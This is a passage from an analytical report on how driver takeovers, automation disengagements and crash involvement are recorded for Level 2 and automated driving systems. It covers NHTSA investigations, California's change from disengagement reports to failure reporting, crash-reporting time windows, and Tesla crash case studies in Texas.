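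The change is harder to notice because speed control stays on. If the whole system switched off, the car would start to slow down, which is the sort of clue Wilson's drivers noticed. When only Autosteer switches off, the driver has to notice the display, a sound or the car drifting.

The logs can't show what these drivers believed. NHTSA's detailed account says the driver "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated Autosteer". The *ODI Resume* (2024), which summarises the case, omits "may have". The more cautious wording is better supported, because a driver who deliberately pulled the wheel and then lost control could leave a similar record. Still, confusion is a plausible explanation for many of these crashes, given that most Tesla owners surveyed by Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues thought lane centring would stay on while they steered.

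One solution is to make the system work the way drivers believe it does. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring when the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. Tesla's system switches off completely, which arguably makes it clearer who is steering, but the survey gives little sign that owners understood this. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, partly to reduce mode confusion. When NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

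We can't tell from the 111 crashes how often drivers miss an override. The investigation didn't include cases where a driver missed one but noticed before anything happened. It also didn't include some crashes, because Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

### What switched the system off?

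Even a detailed recording of what the driver did may not show why a system switched off. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips, from 364 drivers, of Level 2 systems disengaging on real roads. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the disengagement. They selected 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car, and was not about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

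In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to brake or steer before the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou warn that the timing of an input "does not identify the initiating cause of every exit", so this figure doesn't show that drivers ended those takeovers and the system ended the rest. The median gap between the driver's action and the disengagement was only 0.08 seconds, and such small differences depend partly on how the car processes its signals. A driver can also cancel the system with a button and brake a moment later. In a record of only the pedals and steering, this looks the same as the system disengaging on its own and the driver reacting.

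Wang and Zhou looked more closely at 308 disengagements that happened while the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. The driver braked first in 209, steered first in 18 and pressed the accelerator first in 15. In another 54, the driver's only recorded input came more than two seconds before the disengagement. The remaining 12 had no recorded input, so they are the most likely to have been started by the system, although a button press could also explain them.

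The greatest danger often came after the system was off. Time to collision is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the gap was still closing at disengagement, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Someone who checks only the most dangerous moment will therefore often find the driver in control, even if the danger developed while the system was on. The same problem can arise with crashes. NHTSA reported in 2022 that Autopilot had sometimes stopped controlling the vehicle less than a second before impact. The takeover recordings also can't show whether the system would have handled the situation if the driver had left it on.

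### How much is a driver's word worth?

A driver who says after a crash that "Autopilot was on" may be right, sincerely mistaken, or trying to avoid blame. The Pennsylvania driver who said this in 2016 was wrong, according to Tesla's description of the logs, but the logs could not show whether the driver believed it. Manufacturers have a motive to say the system was off, so their unsupported claims deserve caution too.

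If one of the confused drivers in the Warwickshire study had crashed, they would sincerely have given the same account as someone who wanted to blame the car. Matching accounts from several drivers are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the system's design may have misled them all in the same way.

Confident drivers aren't necessarily reliable. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator study in which people using automation rated their own situational awareness higher than people driving manually did. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users, mostly men recruited through online communities. Some interviewees described "random disengagements" that they couldn't explain.

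The EA22002 figures give a rough idea of how often NHTSA's review did not support an initial allegation about Autopilot. NHTSA had too little information on 131 crashes, and it classified about 10% of the rest as unrelated or as cases where Autopilot wasn't fully on. This percentage doesn't measure drivers' honesty, because many of the allegations came from company reports or the media, and the category includes crashes that were unrelated for other reasons.

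Drivers can still provide evidence that the logs lack. A log may show that steering torque ended Autosteer, but only the driver can say whether they meant to end it or thought the car was still steering. An interviewer will learn more by asking what the driver felt, saw and did than by asking which system was on. The interviewer should ask these questions before telling the driver what the log contains.

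## What did disengagement reports show, and why did California drop them?

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report occasions when the car gave up control by itself and many of the times when the test driver took over. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026, saying the reports gave little insight into safety. They had seemed a good way to learn which layer was working, because the drivers were trained and their employers had the cars' data.

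### Which takeovers counted?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company with a permit to test autonomous vehicles to file a disengagement report each year. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprints the original text of the rule. The rule excluded driver assistance, so takeovers from a Level 2 system in a customer's car didn't count.

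It also defined disengagement more narrowly than the usual meaning, which is any end to automated control. Companies had to report a deactivation only if a failure of the technology was detected or if safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. A company didn't have to report a driver switching the system off to go to lunch. If the driver took over because a cyclist was wobbling, the company had to decide whether safety required it, which depended on what the car would have done otherwise.

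The 2014 version required reports to include the type of road, the circumstances, the miles each car drove and how long the driver took to assume control after an alert. It had no field for who started the disengagement. The 2024 version, in the California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, dropped the reaction time and added who started the disengagement: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. It also covered cars with nobody at the wheel.

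### Who started the disengagements?

Test drivers started most of the reported disengagements. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, examined 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023. Drivers started 89% of the disengagements in 2022 and 84% in 2023, or 86% overall. These percentages depend heavily on Apple, which filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports.

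Khan and colleagues found only 542 distinct descriptions of what went wrong, and companies used each one 27 times on average. Bosch wrote 137 of the 304 distinct descriptions in 2023, although it filed only about 5% of that year's reports. Drivers wrote their accounts using prompts from their companies, and the prompts changed between the two years.

Some older reports were even less informative. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues review counted 159,840 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2018. The researchers set aside about 147,000 reports from two companies, partly because the companies had explained every human-started disengagement as "operator takeover", without saying why the person took over.

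The reports gave so little detail that Khan and colleagues could only group the causes roughly. The most common was a wrong prediction of what another road user would do, at 24%, followed by planning problems at 21%. But planning problems fell from 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Changes in which companies were testing and how they described their disengagements may explain that drop more than better software does.

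Baş Kaman and Yücel (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety Through Chaid Modeling*, compared human-started and system-started disengagements in 17,406 reports from 2021 to 2023. Their yearly totals differ somewhat from those of Khan and colleagues, but they too found that drivers started 86% of disengagements. They used text analysis to assign main causes to the reports, and the causes differed sharply depending on whether the driver or the system started the disengagement.

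| Main cause | Started by driver (14,936) | Started by system (2,470) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3,520 (24%) | Not listed |
| Perception | 2,749 (18%) | 63 (3%) |
| Planning | 2,255 (15%) | 403 (16%) |
| General system problem | 1,334 (9%) | 497 (20%) |
| Hardware | Not listed | 1,321 (53%) |

A likely reason is that a car can often detect a dead sensor but may have no sign that it has misjudged where a pedestrian is going. If so, the driver-started disengagements include many failures that the car could not have caught by itself. The evidence is limited because Apple filed 69% of the system-started reports, so the pattern may partly reflect Apple's wording.

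### What a driver's takeover can hide

Humans started 86% of disengagements, but that figure doesn't show whether the automation was mostly fine and the drivers were nervous. Suppose a test car is coming up behind a cyclist and the driver takes over. The car might have been about to slow down anyway, or it might have been visibly steering too close. Or the software might have lost track of the cyclist but still been driving normally, a second away from making its mistake. The report lists the test driver as the initiator in all three cases. In the third, even the driver may call the takeover a precaution, having seen nothing go wrong. As in other cases of preemption, the layer that acts first removes the evidence of what the other would have done.

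Precautionary takeovers were common. According to Khan and colleagues, companies told drivers to take over if they had any doubt about safety, and drivers also took over out of courtesy to other road users or from personal preference. The group sizes in Baş Kaman and Yücel's analysis imply that 1,914 of the driver-started reports, or 13%, mentioned a precautionary disengagement. They also imply that perception was the main cause in 584 of those reports, so a takeover can be a precaution against a real problem.

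Not every disengagement started by the system is a failure. Khan and colleagues review a study of more than 2,500 reports from 2021 in which, for 8% of disengagements, the system correctly switched itself off and no hazard followed.

Companies' practices may also affect who appears to have acted. Five companies, including Motional and Toyota Research Institute, reported a combined 3,620 disengagements from 2021 to 2023 and attributed none of them to the system. At Waymo, the system started 153 of 298 disengagements in 2021 but only 6 of 173 in 2022. Waymo may have changed its software or how it classified disengagements, and the counts alone don't establish which.

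Disengagement rates are also an unreliable way to compare companies, because each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. In 2023 Bosch reported about four disengagements for every ten miles of testing and Waymo about one for every 10,000 miles, but those figures don't show that Waymo's cars were 4,000 times better. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of doubt would also look worse than one that told them to wait.

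### Simulating the drive without the takeover

According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and disregarded disengagements where nothing bad would have happened. The simulations address whether safety required the takeover, which was the question in California's definition.

Simulation is better suited to software than to people. Engineers can load a recording of the road, start the driving software at the moment of the takeover and let it continue to see what it would have done. There is no equivalent way to find out whether the driver facing the stalled van would have braked harder without AEB.

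The result depends on the software behaving the same way in the simulator as on the road, but a fault caused by an overheating processor, for example, might not recur. It also depends on the simulator supplying what the sensors would have detected. Once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, the original camera images no longer match its position. Engineers can generate new images, which may be inaccurate, or give the software a list of already identified objects, which skips the perception step that may have failed.

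Other people's behaviour is even harder to simulate. The recording shows how a cyclist reacted when the test driver braked, but not how the cyclist would have reacted if the car had kept going. Engineers can replay the cyclist's original movements or use a model of how cyclists behave, and the two methods may give different results. They must also decide whether a near miss counts as a bad outcome.

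Small errors in a simulation can change the result. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead. If the simulated system starts braking after half a second, at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops after about 26 metres, short of the pedestrian. If it starts 0.2 seconds later, it needs about 29 metres and hits the pedestrian at roughly 14 km/h. If a company reported only takeovers with a simulated crash, that 0.2-second difference would determine whether it reported this one.

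Running the simulation many times with slightly different timings would show how sensitive the result is. The company would then have to decide how to classify a takeover if, say, 3 of 100 runs ended in a crash. Outsiders would find that decision hard to check, because the company would also have built the driving system, chosen the simulator and set the threshold.

### Why the DMV changed the rule

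Companies had complained about the reports for years. In February 2020, FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* summarised a Reuters article in which developers said the reports were not a relevant or accurate way to measure technical progress. When the California DMV proposed new regulations in April 2025, companies opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and asked the agency to collect reports of system failures instead. The DMV agreed in a revised draft that December. Its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* gives the companies' argument that the old reports could be burdensome and included too many routine events with no bearing on safety.

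The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adopts most of this argument. Companies had told the DMV that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially when a test driver is present. The DMV concluded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wanted data on the system's performance that was not affected by companies' operating decisions or cautious safety practices. That is a good reason for a change, since a public table of disengagements could have discouraged companies from telling their drivers to take over early.

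The DMV's account of the old rule is less convincing. The regulation required companies to report only detected failures and takeovers needed for safe operation, but the DMV says they had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Some companies may have reported more than required, but the DMV could have dealt with this by enforcing or clarifying its definition.

There was also a case for keeping the reports. After companies filed their reports for 2017, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog said that crash and disengagement reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology", as Automotive Testing Technology International reported. It argued that the disengagement reports showed the cars still needed a human driver who could take control. Consumer Watchdog said this years before the 2026 change, but its point about public access still applies,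 because even a flawed report gives outsiders something to question.

### What companies must report now

The California DMV announced the new rules on 28 April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Its *Order to Adopt* requires a company to report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure. The rule defines a system failure much as SAE International does, as a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. The definition covers malfunctions anywhere in the vehicle and includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

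For each failure, the company gives the time, the coordinates and a plain description of the cause, but no field records who started the takeover. Companies must report these failures even if their simulations predict that the car would have been fine.

Some of the new rules took effect immediately, but monthly failure reporting starts 120 days after the regulations take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of the announcement. The old annual reports covered December to November, so takeovers between December 2025 and late August 2026 may not appear in either series unless the DMV collected them separately.

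Companies testing cars without a driver must report immobilisations instead. They state whether the automated system, a remote assistant or something else tried to get the car moving, and who or what eventually moved it. California will therefore know more about which layers acted when a driverless car got stuck than about how a test driver's takeover began.

Companies must also report when the automated system brakes hard on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, and what the system identified as the reason, including "no recognized object". These reports can show a sudden stop for no apparent reason, which might never have appeared in a disengagement report if the driver left the system on. But they won't show a case where the system failed to brake and the driver braked instead.

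### A thousand takeovers under both rules

The biggest uncertainty is what counts as a malfunction. Engineers distinguish faults, such as a broken sensor or a software crash, from functional insufficiencies, where the system works as built but isn't good enough. A car that predicts the wrong path for a cyclist may have nothing broken in it. In the study of 2021 reports, 69% of disengagements came from insufficiencies and 14% from faults.

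Suppose test drivers take control 1,000 times. The numbers here are invented, but the five-to-one ratio of driving errors to malfunctions roughly matches that study. Suppose also that perfect simulations would show that 20 of the precautionary takeovers and 30 of the takeovers after a visible driving error prevented a crash. Under the old rule, one company reports every takeover that wasn't routine, while another reports all malfunctions but uses simulation to filter the rest. The new rule covers only faults if read narrowly, but also visible driving errors if read broadly.

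| Reason for takeover | Takeovers | Old rule, no simulation | Old rule, with simulation | New rule, narrow | New rule, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precaution | 300 | 300 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Visible driving error | 250 | 250 | 30 | 0 | 250 |
| Malfunction | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Reported** | | **600** | **100** | **50** | **300** |

The same car, driven the same way, can produce anywhere from 50 to 600 reports. If a company that followed the old rule without simulation now interprets the new one narrowly, its reports fall by more than 90% even though the car hasn't changed.

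The wording partly supports both readings. "Malfunction" suggests a broken part, but the DMV's list of causes includes weather and other road users' actions, which would be odd if only broken parts counted. "Degraded" performance could also cover a car that drives badly in heavy rain. The broad reading seems closer to the DMV's aim of measuring how well the system performs. The department could settle the question by publishing examples.

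Even on the broad reading, companies don't report the 20 precautionary takeovers that prevented a crash. The old rule without simulation included them, but an outsider could not have told them apart from the other 280. In the table, only simulation separates them, and only because the example assumes that it is always right. The new rule stops companies from using simulation to dismiss a failure, but it doesn't require them to use it to look for a failure that the driver prevented.

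The new rule does have an advantage for the 50 malfunctions. Engineers can often tell from the car's data that a sensor stopped working, but to decide whether safety required a takeover, they have to work out what would have happened without it. If companies all interpret the rule the same way, their failure counts should be easier to compare than their disengagement counts were.

But unlike the old reports, those 50 won't have to record whether the car or the driver detected each malfunction, though a company could mention it in the description of the cause. The car may have detected 45 of the malfunctions and asked the driver to take over, or it may have detected only 5, leaving the driver to notice the rest. The difference matters a great deal to a company that wants to remove the driver, and to a regulator deciding whether to let it.

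The company must also decide why the driver took over before it knows whether it must report the takeover. Companies made a similar judgement under the old rule, but many reported precautionary takeovers anyway, so outsiders could see that these had happened. Now, if a company wrongly classifies a takeover caused by a malfunction as precautionary, there may be no public sign of the mistake. The DMV can demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a failure, along with the system's braking and steering commands, but it first has to know that the takeover happened.

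## When does a crash count as involving automation?

Under California's old rule, companies had to judge whether safety had required each takeover, whereas the federal rule for crashes uses a fixed time window. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires 106 named carmakers, suppliers and operators to report certain crashes on US public roads. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers a crash if a Level 2 system or an ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. Companies don't have to decide whether the system contributed to the crash or was still on at impact.

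The crash must also be serious enough, and the threshold is lower for an ADS.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An airbag deploys | Report within five days | Report within five days |
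| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage only, above $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |
| Property damage only, up to $1,000 | No report | Report the following month if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

Earlier versions of the order also covered Level 2 crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, so a drop in Level 2 reports after June 2025 wouldn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

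AEB is Level 0, so it doesn't make a crash reportable. If a person is driving without assistance and AEB brakes too late, the carmaker doesn't have to report the crash under the order. There is also nothing to report if AEB or a driver prevents the crash. Some people who commented on the order in 2026 wanted it to cover more kinds of incident. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that reports of near misses and successful automated interventions would increase the burden on companies. The data therefore include only crashes that no layer prevented, though a layer may have made them less severe.

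The current order runs for three years from April 2025. While an earlier version was in force, NHTSA announced plans for a rule to make the reporting permanent, according to Mondaq. In May 2026 NHTSA said it was still planning the rule and would leave the order unchanged in the meantime.

### When "engaged" doesn't mean driving

The order defines "engaged" more broadly than everyday usage does. It includes any attempt to hand control to the system during the 30 seconds, even one that was aborted or that the system rejected. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) reports that NHTSA revised the definition in an earlier amendment.

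Suppose a driver presses the button to turn on the Level 2 system on a road with faded lane markings. The system sounds a chime and does not turn on, but the driver misses the chime, relaxes their grip and leaves the road eight seconds later. If an airbag deploys, the manufacturer has to report it as a crash with a Level 2 system engaged, although the system never steered the car.

Including this crash makes sense because the driver thought the car was steering, and NHTSA might never hear about such cases if it asked only about systems that had switched on. But a reader who sees "engaged" in the public data would be wrong to conclude that the car was driving itself.

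### What companies put on the form

The main field for system type is "Automation System Engaged?". NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the data dictionary for reports filed before the June 2025 change, defines it as the highest-level system engaged at any time in the 30-second window. The possible answers are ADS, ADAS (advanced driver assistance system, which here means Level 2) and unknown. Another field records whether the car had an ADS, even if it was not in use.

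Recording the highest level can be misleading in a car with more than one system. A driver might use a Level 3 system in a traffic jam, change to Level 2 as the traffic clears, and hit a lorry 25 seconds later. The correct entry is "ADS", even though the Level 2 system was on at impact. In 2026 IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to record the specific level in use immediately before impact, in addition to the highest level. IIHS also pointed out that the field groups Levels 3 to 5 together, although only a Level 3 system relies on a person to take over. NHTSA left the form unchanged.

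None of the dictionary's 137 fields records whether AEB or the driver braked, or when the automation switched off. A company can put these facts in the written narrative, but it may ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential. So a reader can learn from the fields that a Level 2 system was on at some point, but not which layers responded to the hazard.

Current reports also have an "engagement status". Electrek found many records with statuses such as "unknown" or "reported". According to Electrek, "Verified Engaged" means Tesla confirmed from data the car transmitted that Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was active. Such data is stronger evidence than a driver's recollection.

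However, the company does the verifying. NHTSA decided in 2026 not to require independent checks of the reports, partly because the checks would delay them, though it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and investigates some crashes itself. The status doesn't establish that the system was on at impact, since a system that turned off 29 seconds before the crash still meets the order's definition. It also doesn't show what the system was controlling. One car with this status was travelling at 104 mph before a fatal crash. A driver can press the accelerator while a Level 2 system stays on, so the status alone can't show whether the system or the driver was responsible for that speed.

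An "unknown" status may never change. Companies must update a report if they receive materially new information about engagement, but NHTSA doesn't require them to look for it. The agency expects updates to only about 9% of Level 2 reports, according to its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

### Autopilot's last second

The best-known evidence on when automation shuts off before a crash comes from NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), which reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Forward collision warnings sounded in most of the crashes, though NHTSA gives no exact number, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

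Some people took this as a sign that Tesla was trying to avoid blame. A blog post, *Tesla Accused of Shutting Off Autopilot Moments Before Impact*, quotes an article saying that the finding casts doubt on crash reports that had supposedly cleared the system. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* reported the average as "at least 16 separate instances" of Autopilot shutting off in the last second. But NHTSA did not say that Autopilot shut off in the last second in every crash. If it had switched off 0.3 seconds before impact in ten crashes and two seconds before in the other six, the average would still be just over 0.9 seconds.

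A late shutdown doesn't show intent, because it can have several innocent causes. A driver who looks up at the last moment and brakes will switch Autopilot off. Automatic emergency braking might also turn it off by taking over the brakes, or Autopilot might shut itself off after detecting that it can no longer handle the situation. In its summary, NHTSA doesn't report how many crashes involved each cause, and it doesn't accuse Tesla of shutting the system off to escape responsibility.

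A shutdown in the last second would also be a poor way to keep crashes out of the statistics, because both the order's 30-second window and the five-second window Tesla uses for its own published figures would include them. A company could still mislead people by announcing that Autopilot was off at impact, but the announcement wouldn't show why the system shut down. To show intent, investigators would need further evidence, such as design documents or logs of shutdowns that could not be explained by the driver, AEB or a fault.

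The finding does show that Autopilot's state at impact is a bad guide to who was driving. A surprised driver may need more than a second to reach the brake. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. If the record for one of these crashes listed only "Autopilot off", a reader could conclude that a person had driven into the emergency vehicle, even though Autopilot had been in control for almost the whole approach.

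We can't tell from these 16 crashes how late Autopilot usually switches off. NHTSA selected them because they involved a particular kind of collision, so they would not include a crash in which the driver took over and then swerved off the road.

### Two crashes under three rules

In two invented crashes, a car is travelling at 108 km/h when its Level 2 system switches off. In the first, the system switches off 0.8 seconds before impact, when the car is 24 metres from a stopped lorry. In the second, it switches off 20 seconds before impact, and the car travels another 600 metres. Whether each crash counts as involving automation depends on the rule used to count crashes.

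| When automation ended | Active at impact | Active within 5 seconds | Active within 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds before impact | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| 20 seconds before impact | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |

Only the five-second rule separates the two crashes, but that doesn't necessarily make it the best of the three. When a crash happens 20 seconds after the automation switches off, the automation may or may not have contributed. The driver might have taken over to leave the motorway, driven normally to the end of the slip road and then run a red light, in which case the automation probably had nothing to do with the crash. Or the driver might have nudged the wheel on a long straight road, switched off the steering assistance without noticing, and drifted out of the lane at the next bend. That crash clearly involves automation, even though it had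 been off for 20 seconds.

NHTSA studied in detail 55 crashes that followed a steering override, and 12 of them happened five seconds or more after the override. A five-second rule could miss all 12, more than a fifth of the total. It might still count them, because cruise control stayed on after Autosteer switched off. Under any of the three rules, someone has to decide whether cruise control alone counts as automation.

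A longer window counts more of these crashes, but it also counts more that have nothing to do with automation. Suppose a driver alternates between ten minutes with a Level 2 system on and ten minutes with it off, and crashes are spread evenly over the manual driving. A 30-second rule would count 5% of the manual crashes, and a five-second rule would count less than 1%. In a city, where each manual stretch might last only a minute, the figures would be 50% and 8%. But crashes may cluster soon after takeovers, because drivers often take over when something is already going wrong.

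The best window therefore depends on what the count is for. NHTSA uses the reports to find crashes worth investigating, so a long window makes sense. Investigators can set aside an irrelevant crash, but they may never hear about one that a shorter window left out. NHTSA defends the 30-second window by arguing that handing over control takes time and that drivers may be confused about which mode the vehicle is in. It adds that changing the window would make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

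A long window is less suitable for calculating a crash rate. Dividing the crashes by the miles driven with the system on counts every manual crash in the window but none of the manual miles, which makes the automation look worse than it is. A window that is too short makes it look better than it is, because it leaves out crashes that began with the automation and ended after a late takeover.

Companies' own rules differ as well. Tesla counts a crash if Autopilot was on at impact or switched off in the five seconds before. This rule includes more crashes than one that requires the system to be on at impact, but fewer than NHTSA's longer window. Waymo publishes statistics for cars with nobody at the wheel, so the length of the window hardly matters because no driver can take over in the last few seconds. The two companies' figures therefore measure different things, even before accounting for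 where the cars drive and which crashes are serious enough to count.

NHTSA's staff can separate some of these cases afterwards. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) examined 1,493 crashes in which an ADS had been engaged during the 30 seconds before the crash, and checked separately whether it was still engaged at impact. Espeland (2026), who also analysed 1,493 crashes for the agency, says the results are descriptive and are not claims about safety.

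### Why the totals can't rank carmakers

A carmaker can report a crash only if it knows about it. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 crashes that meet the order's criteria. One receives data automatically from its cars and reports 90. The other relies mostly on customers and hears about 30. Owners mention that the Level 2 system was on in only 15 of those, so it reports 15. The first company would report six times as many crashes as the second, although both had the same number.

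Because of gaps like these, NHTSA says nobody should assume the reports are statistically representative of all crashes. Companies can differ greatly in how quickly they learn about crashes. In 2022, when NHTSA first published the data, Tesla received information from its cars in real time, while other carmakers sometimes didn't learn about crashes for months, according to South China Morning Post's *US likely to single out Tesla for crashes involving Autopilot*.

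Tesla has reported far more Level 2 crashes than any other company. Electrek puts its share at roughly 85% of the industry's total, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Some of that may reflect how its systems perform, but some must come from better data. Electrek believes that Tesla drivers also cover more miles with driver assistance on than other companies' customers. The number of equipped cars is a poor substitute for miles driven with the system on. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Honda had 90 crashes and about six million equipped vehicles, while Tesla had about 830,000 vehicles. These figures don't show how often Honda's drivers had the system on.

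Automatic reporting can miss crashes too. In a letter, Senator Markey's office cites Tesla's warning that a poor mobile connection or damage to a car's communication system may prevent an event from being captured, and argues that this could leave out some of the most serious crashes. This is a real concern for statistics based only on transmitted data. It is probably a smaller problem for NHTSA's reports, because a company must also report crashes it learns about from the police, the news or a lawsuit, and serious crashes are the most likely to come to light that way.

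NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies also sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2. It is working with them to correct this. The distinction can be confusing even when everyone follows the definitions, because the order classifies a prototype by what its developer intends it to become. A prototype robotaxi and a customer's car with driver assistance might drive equally well, each with a person watching the road and ready to take over, but the robotaxi's crashes would count as ADS crashes and the other car's as Level 2 crashes.

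NHTSA's charts now sort crashes by the type of system engaged, not by whether the car had an ADS. They leave out crashes where the company reported the type as unknown. Those crashes are in a separate data file, so anyone who downloads only the ADS and Level 2 files will miss them.

The most basic gap is mileage. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. The "Mileage" field in the older data is the crashed car's odometer reading, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate for the fleet. In 2026 NHTSA declined to add fleet mileage to the order, describing the order as an early-warning system and not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

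NHTSA's forecasts show how easily the totals could mislead. It expects about 5,425 initial reports of ADS crashes a year and 3,704 of Level 2 crashes, although millions of cars have Level 2 systems and far fewer have an ADS. Nearly half of the expected ADS reports, 2,615, are for minor crashes that a company wouldn't have to report if the car had been using a Level 2 system.

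## What happened when the first account of a crash was wrong?

When investigators study a single crash rather than aggregate totals, they can recover the car's data, examine the wreck and compare witnesses' statements. In four US crashes between 2018 and 2026, recorded data corrected or added to the first account of which layer had acted. In two more, both involving Teslas that stopped on freeways, the public records don't show which layer stopped the car.

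### Spring, Texas: the empty driver's seat

On 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and burned. Both men in the car died. According to Engadget, neither was in the driver's seat when responders found them. A relative said the owner had jumped into the back seat at the start of the drive. Electrek later noted that local media had presented the crash as one involving an autonomous vehicle.

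In its preliminary findings that May, the NTSB said home security footage showed the owner getting into the driver's seat. The fire had destroyed the car's onboard data storage and damaged its event data recorder, which keeps a few seconds of data about a crash. The NTSB's laboratory repaired the recorder with help from its manufacturer. By October the agency could report that both front seats had been occupied during the crash and that an impact had damaged the steering wheel. The driver's seat belt was fastened, and the accelerator moved in a way "consistent with driver activity" during the last five seconds, according to CBS News. The car reached 67 mph.

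The driver's seat was empty after the crash, and early reports wrongly inferred that it had been empty before. The driver may have moved to escape the fire.

Investigators also tested a similar Tesla on the same road. Autosteer would not turn on because the road had no lane lines. Cruise control would turn on, but only up to the 30 mph speed limit, so it could not have taken the car to 67 mph. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as the driver's excessive speed and loss of control, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines.

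Nobody can tell from the recorder whether the driver tried to turn on Autopilot or used cruise control for the first few seconds. The destroyed storage device might have shown this. The answer would not change the probable cause, but it could determine whether a crash like this counts as involving automation under NHTSA's reporting order, which covers even rejected attempts to turn a system on.

The recorder was informative partly because the drive was short. The car travelled only about 550 feet (168 metres) before leaving the road. At 39 mph, its speed before the final acceleration, it would cover about half that distance in five seconds. After an hour on a motorway, the same recording would show who was pressing the accelerator at the end, but not what had led to the crash.

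### Katy, Texas: engaged but overridden

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the authorities he had been using driver assistance, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also told police he had passed out.

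Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He added that the car had reached 73 mph and that the driver was still pressing the pedal after the crash. Bloomberg News quoted this post but paraphrased it as saying the system "wasn't engaged", which is a different claim.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, gave the first official account of the data. It confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, and then "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

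On this account, the driver was right that the system was on, and Elluswamy was right that the driver had overridden it. Their statements seem to contradict each other only if a system must be either fully on or fully off.

| State of the system | Who controls the speed | Was the system on? |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged, accelerator not pressed | The system | Yes |
| Engaged but overridden with the accelerator | The driver | Depends on the definition |
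| Off | The driver | No |

A yes-or-no field can't represent three states, so "engaged but overridden" has to be recorded as one or the other. If it is recorded as "yes", a reader may think the software was controlling the speed when the car passed people's homes at 70 mph. If it is recorded as "no", the reader won't know that the driver had handed over control moments earlier and may still have expected the car to turn at the end of the street.

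A third value would help but would not be enough. A driver can take over the speed while the system keeps steering, or take over the steering while the system keeps controlling the speed, as happened in the override crashes in EA22002. A record therefore needs separate entries for steering and speed. The NTSB has not said whether the Tesla in Katy was still steering itself while the driver held the pedal down.

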